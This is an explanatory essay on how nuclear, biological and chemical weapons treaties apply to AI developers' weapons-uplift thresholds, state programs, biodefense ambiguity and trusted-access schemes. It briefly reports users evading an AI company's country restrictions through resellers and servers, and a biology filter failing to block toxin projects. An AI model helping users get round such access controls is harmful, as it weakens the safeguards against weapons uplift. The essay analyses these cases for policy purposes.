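Governments signed the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) in 1968, and it took effect in 1970. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before January 1, 1967 (text from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs). Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state. The definition doesn't depend on how a government behaves or how many warheads it has. China qualifies because it tested a bomb in 1964, and no new country can qualify because the cutoff has passed.

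The main duties depend on the group:

- Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever". It also forbids them to help "any non-nuclear-weapon State" make or acquire such weapons.
- Article II forbids non-nuclear-weapon states to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and to seek or receive help in making them.
- Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards, a system of inspections and accounting, on all nuclear material in peaceful use.
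- Article VI requires every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

No clause forbids the five to develop, build or improve nuclear weapons, because the ban on making them is in Article II.

Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bans the transfer of nuclear weapons to any recipient, but its ban on helping to build them covers only help to non-nuclear-weapon states. The United States may therefore help British designers build a warhead, because Britain tested its first bomb in 1952 and so counts as a nuclear-weapon state, but it may not give Britain a finished one.

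The two governments have cooperated in this way since they signed the Mutual Defence Agreement in 1958, ten years before the NPT. The agreement lets them exchange classified information about warhead design, and a 1959 amendment allowed transfers of nuclear material and the non-nuclear parts of weapons. Britain still builds its own warheads, which keeps the cooperation within Article I. Article I would also allow the US government to supply an AI model that improved British warhead simulations. It would forbid the same help to German designers, and Germany would break Article II by asking for it. It would also forbid help to designers in India, Pakistan or Israel, since "any non-nuclear-weapon State" includes countries that never joined the treaty.

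The NPT places no matching duty on non-nuclear-weapon states to refuse assistance. Article III bars all members from supplying nuclear material or specialized equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material is under International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards, but it doesn't mention information. Read literally, the treaty does not stop Canada from explaining warhead design to another country, although doing so would defeat the treaty's purpose and probably break other rules. An AI model mostly supplies information, so this gap matters more for AI than for centrifuges.

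Members also disagree about what counts as a transfer. The United States keeps nuclear weapons in some allied countries. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that several states criticized this practice at the treaty's latest review conference. Western European governments defended it as compatible with the letter of the treaty. They usually argue that no transfer has taken place because the weapons stay under American control in peacetime.

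### Treaties with one rule for everyone

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and exempts no group of members from its ban. Under Article I, each member promises never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. The convention defines these weapons partly by purpose, so it allows defensive research.

Article III forbids members to transfer such weapons to any recipient. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Biological Weapons Convention* summarizes the article as also banning assistance to "anyone", but the treaty's text bans only assistance to "any State, group of States or international organizations". Read literally, that text is the reverse of the Seoul ministers' wording. Members have since declared at review conferences that Article III also covers recipients below the level of the state. The ban always covered help to a government's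 biological weapons program, whether or not that government had joined the treaty.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is worded more broadly. Its members may not develop, produce, acquire, keep or use chemical weapons, and may not "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention forbids. According to *Information About the Convention*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, this covers acts by individuals, groups or another state. Members also had to destroy their existing stockpiles. The United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023, but the NPT has never required it to dismantle any nuclear warheads.

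The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, often called the ban treaty, follows the same pattern. It entered into force on January 22, 2021, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). Members may not develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. They may not help anyone else do so, and the text published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also bars them from seeking or receiving such help. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on assistance, encouragement, or inducement* interprets the ban on helping others as covering help to states, alliances, companies, non-state actors and individuals.

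| Treaty | Members whose arsenals it does not ban | Whom members may not help to make the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | United States, Russia, United Kingdom, France, China | Any non-nuclear-weapon state (a duty of those five only) |
| Biological Weapons Convention | None | Any state, group of states or international organization |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | None | Anyone |
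| Ban treaty | None | Anyone |

### What "CBRN" hides

Suppose a developer's weapons threshold counts uplift only to programs that break a treaty, and a new model would help government scientists in France and Germany. Help with a nerve agent or a pathogen for use as a weapon would count for both countries, because both belong to the chemical and biological weapons conventions and neither has an exemption. Help with a nuclear warhead would count for Germany but not for France, at least on the view that the French arsenal is lawful. The developer would therefore need to know which countries had joined each treaty and, for nuclear weapons, which five are exceptions.

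The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons programs for all its members, but the NPT does not prohibit every state's nuclear weapons program. A threshold that covers all CBRN weapons at once, as Anthropic's state program threshold did, obscures this difference. A reader thinking of biology may assume that "state program" means an illegal program, and may not notice that this isn't always true of nuclear weapons.

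No treaty specifically bans states from having radiological weapons (the R in CBRN), which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The NPT applies to "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", and radiological weapons are neither. A threshold based on treaty violations would hardly cover a radiological weapons program, even if North Korea ran it.

Legality also depends on who gives the help. Ireland belongs to the ban treaty, which would forbid its government to assist French warhead designers. Britain does not belong, and the NPT would allow its government to assist them. So even an AI company that knows exactly which program would benefit could find that it is allowed to provide a service from its London office but not from its Dublin office.

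### Are the five arsenals lawful?

The argument that the five nuclear-weapon states' arsenals are lawful relies on the structure of the NPT. Its drafters defined a group of nuclear-weapon states, gave them separate duties and, in Article VIII, let each block any amendment. They would hardly have done this if they thought these states were already breaking the law by having the weapons. In 1995, members extended the treaty indefinitely and again set no date for disarmament.

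Critics reply that defining the five as nuclear-weapon states doesn't permit them to keep their weapons. Article IX defines the term only "for the purposes of this Treaty", and no clause gives the five a right to keep their weapons. In the preamble, members express the wish to eliminate nuclear weapons from national arsenals. *Is the NPT too big to fail* (Gaillot, 2026) describes the treaty as a "grand bargain" in which most members give up nuclear weapons, the five commit to eventual disarmament, and everyone may use nuclear energy peacefully. On this view, the five can't keep the treaty's benefits forever while putting off disarmament.

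The text of Article VI gives the critics only limited support. It requires members to negotiate but does not require them to disarm, and the words "at an early date" apply to ending the arms race rather than to disarmament.

The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, read the duty more strictly in an advisory opinion of 1996. The judges held unanimously that states must pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith and also bring them to a conclusion. On the weapons themselves, the court was divided:

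- By eleven votes to three, it found no comprehensive and universal ban on the threat or use of nuclear weapons as such.
- By seven votes to seven, with the president's casting vote deciding, it held that threat or use would generally violate the law of armed conflict.
- In the same divided vote, it said it could not decide about extreme self-defense, when a state's very survival is at stake.

Both sides cite the opinion, but it is advisory, and the judges were asked about the threat or use of nuclear weapons. They did not rule on whether a state may possess nuclear weapons or design new ones, and a developer would need to know both to classify a weapons laboratory.

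Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, argues that none of the five nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to comply with Article VI, because no nuclear-armed states are negotiating reductions, and Russia and the United States have no agreed limits on their arsenals for the first time since 1972. This is a strong case that the five are breaking their duty to negotiate, but it doesn't show that their warheads are illegal, since a duty to negotiate disarmament doesn't ban them from having weapons in the meantime.

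Article VI has more force against new weapons than against old ones. A government can plausibly say that keeping its existing warheads safe is compatible with ending the arms race, but this is harder to say about building warheads with new military capabilities. A developer that wanted to follow Article VI closely could therefore count help with new designs toward its threshold and leave out help with maintenance. But the two kinds of work share much of the same physics and computer code, so the developer would struggle to tell them apart from a user's questions.

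The ban treaty doesn't bind the five because none of them has joined it. NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* records that every nuclear-armed state boycotted the 2017 negotiations, as did most NATO countries, and that the United States had called such efforts "unrealistic". A general custom against possession is also hard to show while nine states possess the weapons and many of their allies rely on them. Supporters can still cite the treaty's membership as evidence that much of the world regards the weapons as illegitimate. It had 75 members and another 26 signatories when its first review conference opened on November 30, 2026, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026). Participants affirmed that the ban treaty complements the NPT, VietnamPlus reports in *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review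 Conference*.

The more persuasive reading is that no rule binding on the five recognized nuclear-weapon states forbids them to have nuclear weapons, although they are probably in breach of their duty to negotiate disarmament. An AI developer could accept this and still count help to their programs toward its uplift thresholds, because the harm a warhead can do does not depend on whether it is legal.

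### The failed review of 2026

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and in 2026 they had a chance to make the disarmament duty more specific. They met in New York from late April to May 22 and, for the third review in a row, failed to agree on a final document. The conference president, Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, did not put the last draft forward because he saw no consensus.

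The most visible dispute was over naming Iran. The draft stated that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Article II already forbids this to every non-nuclear-weapon state, including Iran, while it remains a member. But Article X allows any member to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, so "never" went further than the treaty, and only for Iran. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites that were under International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards. The draft also lost a paragraph on North Korea's program, apparently because Russia objected.

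The members had all accepted a general rule for non-nuclear-weapon states but could not agree to apply it to one such state by name. An AI developer that published a list of dangerous programs would be taking a position in the same disputes.

Observers disagree about how far Iran explains the review conference's failure. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees a deadlock over a single regional issue. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also treats Iran as the main cause, but adds that other disputes were close to emerging. It also notes that Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural agreement on strengthening the review process. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, thinks the focus on Iran hides how weak the draft was.

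The wording on disarmament supports Wan. Flatoff and Kimball describe the five working together to remove specific commitments from successive drafts. The final draft called on them only to engage in "constructive dialogue", which "could facilitate future arms control discussions". Even if every member had accepted that draft, it would not have declared the five arsenals unlawful or set a date for their elimination.

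None of the five denied having a duty under Article VI. The American delegate, Christopher Yeaw, said that all five had responsibilities under it and called for talks among them. China's delegate replied that the United States was trying to shift the "special and primary responsibilities" of the country with the largest arsenal onto others. They disagreed about who should move first, but this does not mean they agreed that the weapons are illegal.

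The failure of the talks did not change anyone's legal duties. Experts cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) said that the treaty still exists but has less legitimacy. A developer could still use the NPT to justify exempting American or French programs, though many members think the five recognized nuclear-weapon states have not kept their side of the treaty's bargain.

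### How the treaties reach a company

Treaties bind the states that join them, so an AI company can't violate the NPT or the Chemical Weapons Convention directly. Treaty rules apply to a company mainly when a government writes them into national law.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most explicit of the treaties about private conduct. Article VII, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces, requires each member to prohibit people and organizations ("natural and legal persons") from doing on its territory what the convention forbids to states. Members must back the prohibition with criminal penalties and extend those penalties to their own citizens abroad, but the clause on conduct abroad mentions only natural persons. An American engineer who helped a chemical weapons program from an overseas office would therefore remain subject to American criminal law, while the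 convention would leave regulation of her employer's foreign subsidiary mainly to the country where it operates. India implemented the convention's central prohibitions by attaching them to a national act and giving them the force of law, as a schedule published by its National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention shows.

The Biological Weapons Convention requires members to take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent forbidden activity on their territory, but does not specify that these include criminal law. The United States passed a criminal law that covers anyone who knowingly helps "a foreign state or any organization" to acquire a biological weapon. That law therefore already prohibits a developer in California from knowingly helping another government's biological weapons program, even an ally's.

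The NPT has no clause on national criminal law. Governments control private help to foreign nuclear programs mainly through secrecy laws and export rules. Resolution 1540 adds little when a company helps a government's own warhead designers, because the resolution focuses on non-state actors and those designers work for a state.

Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a private company's conduct also counts as the state's if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. If the US government hired an AI developer to help German scientists design a warhead, the United States would break Article I. If the scientists bought an ordinary subscription and hid what they were doing, it would be much harder to show that the United States had assisted them.

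The criminal law has a similar limit, because it mostly punishes people who know what they are helping with. A developer can sell access to a model that gives a hidden chemical weapons program a great deal of uplift and commit no crime, as long as the developer doesn't know about the program. An uplift test before release can't show whether the help would be legal, because the developer doesn't yet know who the users will be. Legality is easier to judge once a particular government asks for access and explains what it wants the model for.

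## When does defensive research count as a weapons program?

Under the biological and chemical weapons conventions, whether an experiment is lawful depends on its purpose, so the same experiment can be lawful in one laboratory and unlawful in another. Outsiders rarely know the purpose, so a developer that wants to single out weapons programs has to rely on somebody's judgment about which governments are lying. Anthropic has relied mainly on American intelligence.

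### The purpose test

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The ban depends on purpose rather than on a list of agents, so a government may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to make a bomb. Type and quantity are evidence of purpose. A vaccine laboratory needs only a small amount of a pathogen, so a government that grows tons of it would struggle to justify this as vaccine research.

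Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention does not mention research. Laboratory work becomes unlawful only when it turns into development, and no clause defines when that happens. The article also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use biological agents or toxins "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", with no exception for protective work.

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies a similar test. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as protection against chemical weapons, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The convention also limits each member to a total of one metric ton of the most dangerous listed chemicals and requires members to declare the sites that make them.

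### Who can check

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to compare these declarations with what is on the site. Inspection doesn't catch everything. After Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile, OPCW investigators concluded that its air force had kept using chemical weapons. Still, the inspectors gave other governments evidence to cite besides their own intelligence.

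The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Members are supposed to report their biodefense programs to one another every year, but many don't, and nobody verifies the reports. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged attack, but not a suspicious laboratory.

Members spent six years negotiating a system of declarations and visits, until the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that visits would not catch a cheater and would expose biodefense and company secrets. The first objection has some merit, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use much the same equipment, and staff could remove evidence before visitors arrived.

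### A weapons program that looked like research

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons program. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes the government set up in the early 1970s. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military was responsible.

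Even a deadly accident left outsiders arguing for 13 years. Defectors did more to expose the program than any treaty procedure. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to mutual visits in 1992, but the visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its military laboratories.

Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) notes that most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Ken Alibek, a deputy director who defected, described colleagues who learned the program's real aim only after promotion to an inner circle. A scientist's sincere account of why she does her research is therefore weak evidence of what her government intends to use it for.

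### Three American projects

On September 4, 2001, *The New York Times* disclosed three secret American projects:

- In Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet, filled with harmless material, to learn how well the original would work.
- In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency tested whether a small team could set up a germ production plant from commercially available equipment without attracting notice. The plant made harmless bacteria.
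- In Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described, to check whether the American vaccine still worked against it.

The government argued that all three projects were protective. To defend against a weapon, you have to know what it can do, and neither Clear Vision nor Bacchus used a dangerous agent. This argument is convincing for Bacchus. Jefferson also fits the treaty's text if the quantities stayed small and the aim really was to test the vaccine.

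Clear Vision is harder to defend. According to the newspaper, some officials argued at the time that the ban on weapons has no protective exception, so a member may not build even a partial model of a germ bomb. Defenders of the CIA could reply that the ban covers only devices designed for hostile purposes, and that a test copy containing no biological agent has no such purpose. But that reading would let any government caught with a bomblet claim it was a test copy.

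The secrecy also mattered. The United States had left the projects out of its annual reports to other treaty members. If American analysts had found a hidden production plant and germ bomblets in Russia, they would hardly have assumed that the work was defensive. No treaty body ever ruled on the three projects.

### Who makes the accusations

The best-known public list of suspects is a yearly US government report on compliance with arms control treaties. In its April 2025 edition, the State Department (2025) discussed four countries under the Biological Weapons Convention. The wording of the accusations differs a good deal from country to country:

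- North Korea: the 2025 report "assesses" that the country has an offensive program and, as Radio Free Asia reports, dates its capabilities to at least the 1960s.
- Russia: other recent editions assess that Russia maintains an offensive program, in violation of the convention.
- Iran: those editions assess that Iran has not abandoned its intention to research agents for offensive purposes.
- China: they express concern about military research and say that the United States lacks the information to determine whether China eliminated a historical program.

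"Assesses" introduces an analyst's judgment, not an established fact, and the sentence on North Korea gives no confidence level (high, moderate or low). A developer that treated all four countries as having weapons programs would combine two alleged programs, one alleged intention and one open question. Press summaries are also less precise. The Washington Times (2025) reported that research in Russia, North Korea and Iran "raises concerns", a much weaker claim than the department made about North Korea.

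The chemical accusations cover different countries. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022) lists Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria as the countries that the State Department accused that year of failing to keep their commitments. Myanmar was accused of not declaring an old program, so being on the list does not mean that a country was making weapons. According to Arms Control Today, a later edition of the department's report accused Russia of repeatedly using riot control agents as a method of warfare in Ukraine, which the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids. North Korea never joined the convention, so a list of treaty violators would leave it out, although Western governments believe it has a large chemical stockpile.

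The judgments also change over time. In 2012 the department called it "unclear" whether Russia was meeting its biological obligations. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organization, complained in *Annual Compliance Report* that the department's report reflected the Obama administration's policy preferences. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report on Adherence to and Compliance with* (2019) notes that Russia was the only country with a biological profile in 2018 and that the 2019 edition added others. New intelligence may explain these changes, or an administration may have become more willing to accuse countries. Outsiders can't tell which, because the evidence is mostly secret.

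The report also covers the United States, and the State Department consults the Departments of Defense and Energy on it, both of which run biodefense research. Kimball records in *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* that the State Department found the United States in compliance with all of its obligations for 2019. That may well be true, but the US government was assessing its own conduct.

### Accusations against the United States

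Russia and China reject these findings and make accusations of their own. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* quotes a Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman who dismissed one edition for its "lack of any conclusive evidence" and said it suppressed any mention of Washington's own imperfect compliance.

In March 2022, shortly after invading Ukraine, Russia claimed that the United States was funding biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that the UN was not aware of any such program and had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate. Russia then called a formal meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention's members, which ended without agreement. In November it asked the Security Council to set up a commission to investigate its claims. Only Russia and China voted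 in favor, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained.

The evidence for Russia's claim was poor. The documents Russia released mostly described disease surveillance and public health work, which the United States had funded openly for years. But the members had no procedure for declaring the claim false, and they have none for confirming the American claims about Russia. Even if the proposal had won enough votes, any of the three Western opponents could have vetoed it, as Russia could veto an investigation of itself.

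China backed Russia's proposal and has called on the United States to accept international verification. In 2021 it asked the World Health Organization to investigate Fort Detrick, the US Army's biodefense center, as a possible source of COVID-19. China offered no good evidence for that theory, and the organization doesn't enforce the weapons treaty. China's demand for verification is more reasonable, since the United States rejected the 2001 draft.

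### The same request from two laboratories

A biodefense team and a weapons team can gain the same uplift from the same answer, but purpose matters when a developer decides whose requests to answer. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against.

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes five cases in which scientists outside its supported countries used Claude for biology that could serve medicine or weapons. It does not claim that any of them intended harm. One case was a grant application to modify the chikungunya virus in ways that might help vaccine designers or make the virus more dangerous. The company grew more suspicious partly because the applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute. But Fort Detrick is also a military research site, so a military location can distinguish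 offensive from defensive work only if you already distrust that military.

Anthropic also points to the scientists' use of resellers and American servers to hide their location. This is weak evidence of a weapons purpose, because people in those countries can't use Claude without a workaround of this kind. In another case, a researcher told Claude to keep the identity of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports to a national program. That is more suspicious, although secrecy is also common in defensive work, as the three American projects showed.

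For a project on venom toxins, Anthropic cites "international compliance assessments" that raise concerns about the country's work on that class of toxin and about its use of AI. It does not name the country or the assessments. One possible source is the State Department's report, whose 2025 edition described Chinese military toxin research that used AI, according to The Washington Times. If Anthropic relied on that report, part of its evidence about a particular scientist was one government's suspicion of another.

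The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It doesn't report a similar search of American or allied institutions, so one can't conclude from this figure that adversaries do more dual-use work than anyone else. The findings as a whole "met some skepticism", according to *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters report in Business Standard.

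Anthropic's filter largely didn't block the venom and toxin projects, because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic concludes that a filter can't reliably detect intent in such technical work, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programs for trusted users.

### Who gets past the filters

In 2025, Anthropic already let some users work without its biology filters, after manually checking that their organizations were legitimate, followed its policies and kept information secure. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the public can now use Fable 5.1, while only trusted users can use Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a program, set up with the US government, that gives life sciences professionals access to Mythos-class models.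 Foreign laboratories had little chance of early access, because Mythos 5 remained restricted to approved US organizations even after Washington lifted its wider restrictions in 2026, according to ERP Today's *life sciences AI*.

OpenAI is more open to foreigners. It offers GPT-Rosalind, its specialized biology model, to vetted developers of defensive tools anywhere in the world and, separately, to "select U.S. government and allied partners" with approved health and biodefense missions (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). For its ordinary models, the terms in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* allow for government customers and don't mention nationality.

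| Program | Who may qualify | Foreign governments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos-class models for biology | Life sciences professionals, in a program set up with the US government | Mythos 5 was limited to approved US organizations in mid-2026 |
| OpenAI, Rosalind Biodefense | Qualified developers of defensive tools worldwide | Government-affiliated teams may apply |
| OpenAI, government access to GPT-Rosalind | Selected agencies with approved health or biodefense missions | "Allied" partners only |
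| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organizations with a legitimate research purpose | Possible, with no country named in the terms |

OpenAI does not define "allied" in the announcement or name a foreign government that has received access. It does name Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which also designs nuclear weapons, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which plans to use the model partly for "emerging biothreat characterization". That means studying what a new threat could do, which Clear Vision and Jefferson were also meant to do. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* that OpenAI said it had briefed the White House and several federal agencies beforehand.

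The checks on applicants mostly concern their institutions. Under the biology access terms, applicants must prove their identity and affiliation and show a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* adds checks on biosafety and security. Many Biopreparat scientists could have met these conditions honestly, with a real institute, vaccine project and locked laboratory, so only distrust of the Soviet government would have kept them out.

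OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) does set one limit by type of work. It rules out dangerous gain-of-function research (experiments that give a pathogen harmful new properties), even for trusted defenders. This would probably exclude a project like Jefferson, which the US government considered lawful defense. But OpenAI takes its definition from a US executive order "or any successor U.S. government framework", so a French biodefense laboratory using the model would have to follow the US definition and any later changes to it.

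## Where do India, Pakistan, Israel and states able to build a bomb fit?

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes five of them as nuclear-weapon states. India, Pakistan and Israel are not violating the NPT by having these weapons, because they never joined it. North Korea joined and later announced that it was leaving. Other countries, such as Japan, South Korea and Iran, have no nuclear weapons but could build them more or less quickly. A threshold that refers to "state programs" hardly describes these countries.

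### Four arsenals outside the treaty's list

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and five more in May 1998, and Pakistan tested its own later that month. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, defended India's tests that autumn in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), correctly writing that they "violated no international treaty obligations". The UN Security Council had condemned the Indian and Pakistani tests in June and called on both countries to stop developing nuclear weapons, but it did not use its enforcement powers, and India rejected the call.

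The NPT still bars the five recognized nuclear-weapon states from helping India or Pakistan build nuclear weapons. In 2008, supplier countries exempted India from their restrictions on civilian nuclear trade, but the exemption did not make India a recognized nuclear-weapon state.

India and Pakistan have no such freedom with biological and chemical weapons, since both belong to the conventions banning them. Singh cites India's membership as evidence that India supports disarmament when the rules are the same for everyone. He does not mention that India declared a stockpile of chemical weapons in 1997, five years after promising Pakistan never to develop or acquire them. India finished destroying the stockpile in 2009.

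Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, that it has about 90 warheads. They also describe construction near its Dimona reactor. Israel has not disclosed the purpose of this work, which may be a new reactor to produce plutonium. US officials have long avoided confirming the arsenal too, so a developer that based its list of weapons programs on US public statements could leave Israel out.

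Israel is also the only one of the four that is not a party to any of the three main treaties, although it has signed the Chemical Weapons Convention and so must not defeat that treaty's purpose. A threshold based on treaty violations would therefore miss any chemical or biological weapons Israel had, though not being a party isn't evidence that it has them.

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. It gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993 and suspended the notice in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. Critics objected that Article X requires a new notice of three months, and some added that a state already in breach cannot escape its duties by leaving. NPT members have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid.

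A developer doesn't have to settle it either, because after North Korea's first test in 2006, the Security Council issued a binding order for the country to abandon its nuclear weapons and all its other weapons of mass destruction. The order covers chemical weapons too, although North Korea never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, rejects the order. In November 2026 he said he would treat any denial of the nuclear status written into his country's constitution as a declaration of war, according to Vedomosti's *Ким Чен Ын* (2026).

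| State | Warheads, January 2026 (SIPRI) | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | About 190 | Never joined | Member | Member |
| Pakistan | About 170 | Never joined | Member | Member |
| Israel | About 90 | Never joined | Never joined | Signed, not ratified |
| North Korea | About 60 | Withdrawal disputed | Member | Never joined |
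| Iran, Japan, South Korea, Saudi Arabia | None known | Members | Members | Members |

Kristensen and Korda base these figures mainly on what they know of each country's missiles and aircraft and on how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium it has probably made. The uncertainty is considerable. They think North Korea has assembled around 60 warheads but has material for at least 90. They estimate that France and China, both recognized nuclear-weapon states, have about 290 and 620 warheads, so India's arsenal is about two-thirds the size of France's.

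### How analysts estimate latency

Nuclear latency is the ability of a state without nuclear weapons to build them fairly quickly. Analysts usually estimate it in two parts. The first is how long the state would need to obtain enough weapons-grade uranium or plutonium for one bomb, often called its breakout time. They can calculate this from the size of the existing stock, how far the state has enriched it, and the capacity of its plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency's standard quantity for such purposes is roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. For plutonium, this is eight kilograms.

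The second part is the time needed to turn the material into a weapon that works and fits on a missile or an aircraft. This depends on designers and past experiments that inspectors mostly don't see, so the estimates rely on intelligence and vary widely. If M is the time for the material and W the time for the weapon, a state that works on both at once needs about

T = max(M, W)

because it has to wait for whichever takes longer.

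The two parts can take very different amounts of time. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran wanted to keep its breakout time at a year or more. By 2024, after the United States had left the deal and Iran had expanded its enrichment, American officials estimated it at one or two weeks. Neither figure included the time to build the weapon, which most analysts expected to take between several months and more than a year.

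Estimates of how quickly Japan could build a bomb vary tenfold, even though inspectors have good data. All of Japan's nuclear material is under International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards, and the country accounts for its plutonium every year. It owns about 44 metric tons of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. The eight or so tons inside Japan would come to about a thousand of the agency's standard quantities. Commentators have often claimed that Japan could have a bomb within six months or a year, but in 2006 the newspaper *Sankei Shimbun* reported on an internal government estimate that a prototype warhead was three to five years away. Since 1967, Japanese governments have professed a policy of not making, owning or hosting nuclear weapons.

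Scholars who compare many countries use cruder measures, such as whether a state has ever run an enrichment or reprocessing plant, or how many nuclear engineers it has. These measures give little indication of how soon a particular government could build a bomb.

### Iran at the end of 2026

Iran is still a member of the NPT, and its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, repeated on November 1 that it upholds its commitments (Khatiri, 2026, *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*). But in September the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency referred Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to comply with its safeguards obligations, with 23 votes in favor and Russia, China and Niger against (Al-Ahed News, *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*). Failing to account for nuclear material is a breach, but it doesn't prove that a government is building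 a bomb.

Nobody outside Iran can estimate its breakout time with any confidence. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspectors have since visited only the Bushehr power plant. The Insider's *AP* reports that the IAEA puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kilograms, a figure the agency cannot verify. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* describes that level as a short technical step from the 90% used in bombs. M may be a matter of weeks if Iran still has access to the uranium and to working centrifuges, but it could be much longer if the uranium lies under rubble. The agency's director, Rafael Grossi, told reporters on November 18 that he could not say where the material was or what had happened to it (Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي*).

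Iran refuses to let inspectors return to the bombed sites while the United States threatens further attacks. Support for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty has spread beyond hardliners in parliament. On November 12 the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, asked the authorities to study withdrawal and revise the country's defense doctrine, La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran : l'Assemblée des experts veut examiner une sortie du TNP* (2026) reports. The speaker of parliament had not yet approved a withdrawal bill for debate. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said Iran remained committed to not building weapons but might leave the treaty in response to threats.

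One lawmaker went further, claiming that the attacks had already pushed Iran out of the treaty, so it didn't need to announce its withdrawal (TASS's *Iran actually no longer NPT member after strikes on its nuclear facilities*). This is legally wrong, because Article X requires a member to give notice and explain its reasons.

A developer that judged states by treaty breaches would therefore rank Iran, which has no known warheads, as a worse case than Israel, which has about 90. The order would reverse if the developer counted warheads instead. Iran says it has no weapons program, and the IAEA can neither confirm nor refute this while its inspectors are shut out.

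### South Korea and Saudi Arabia

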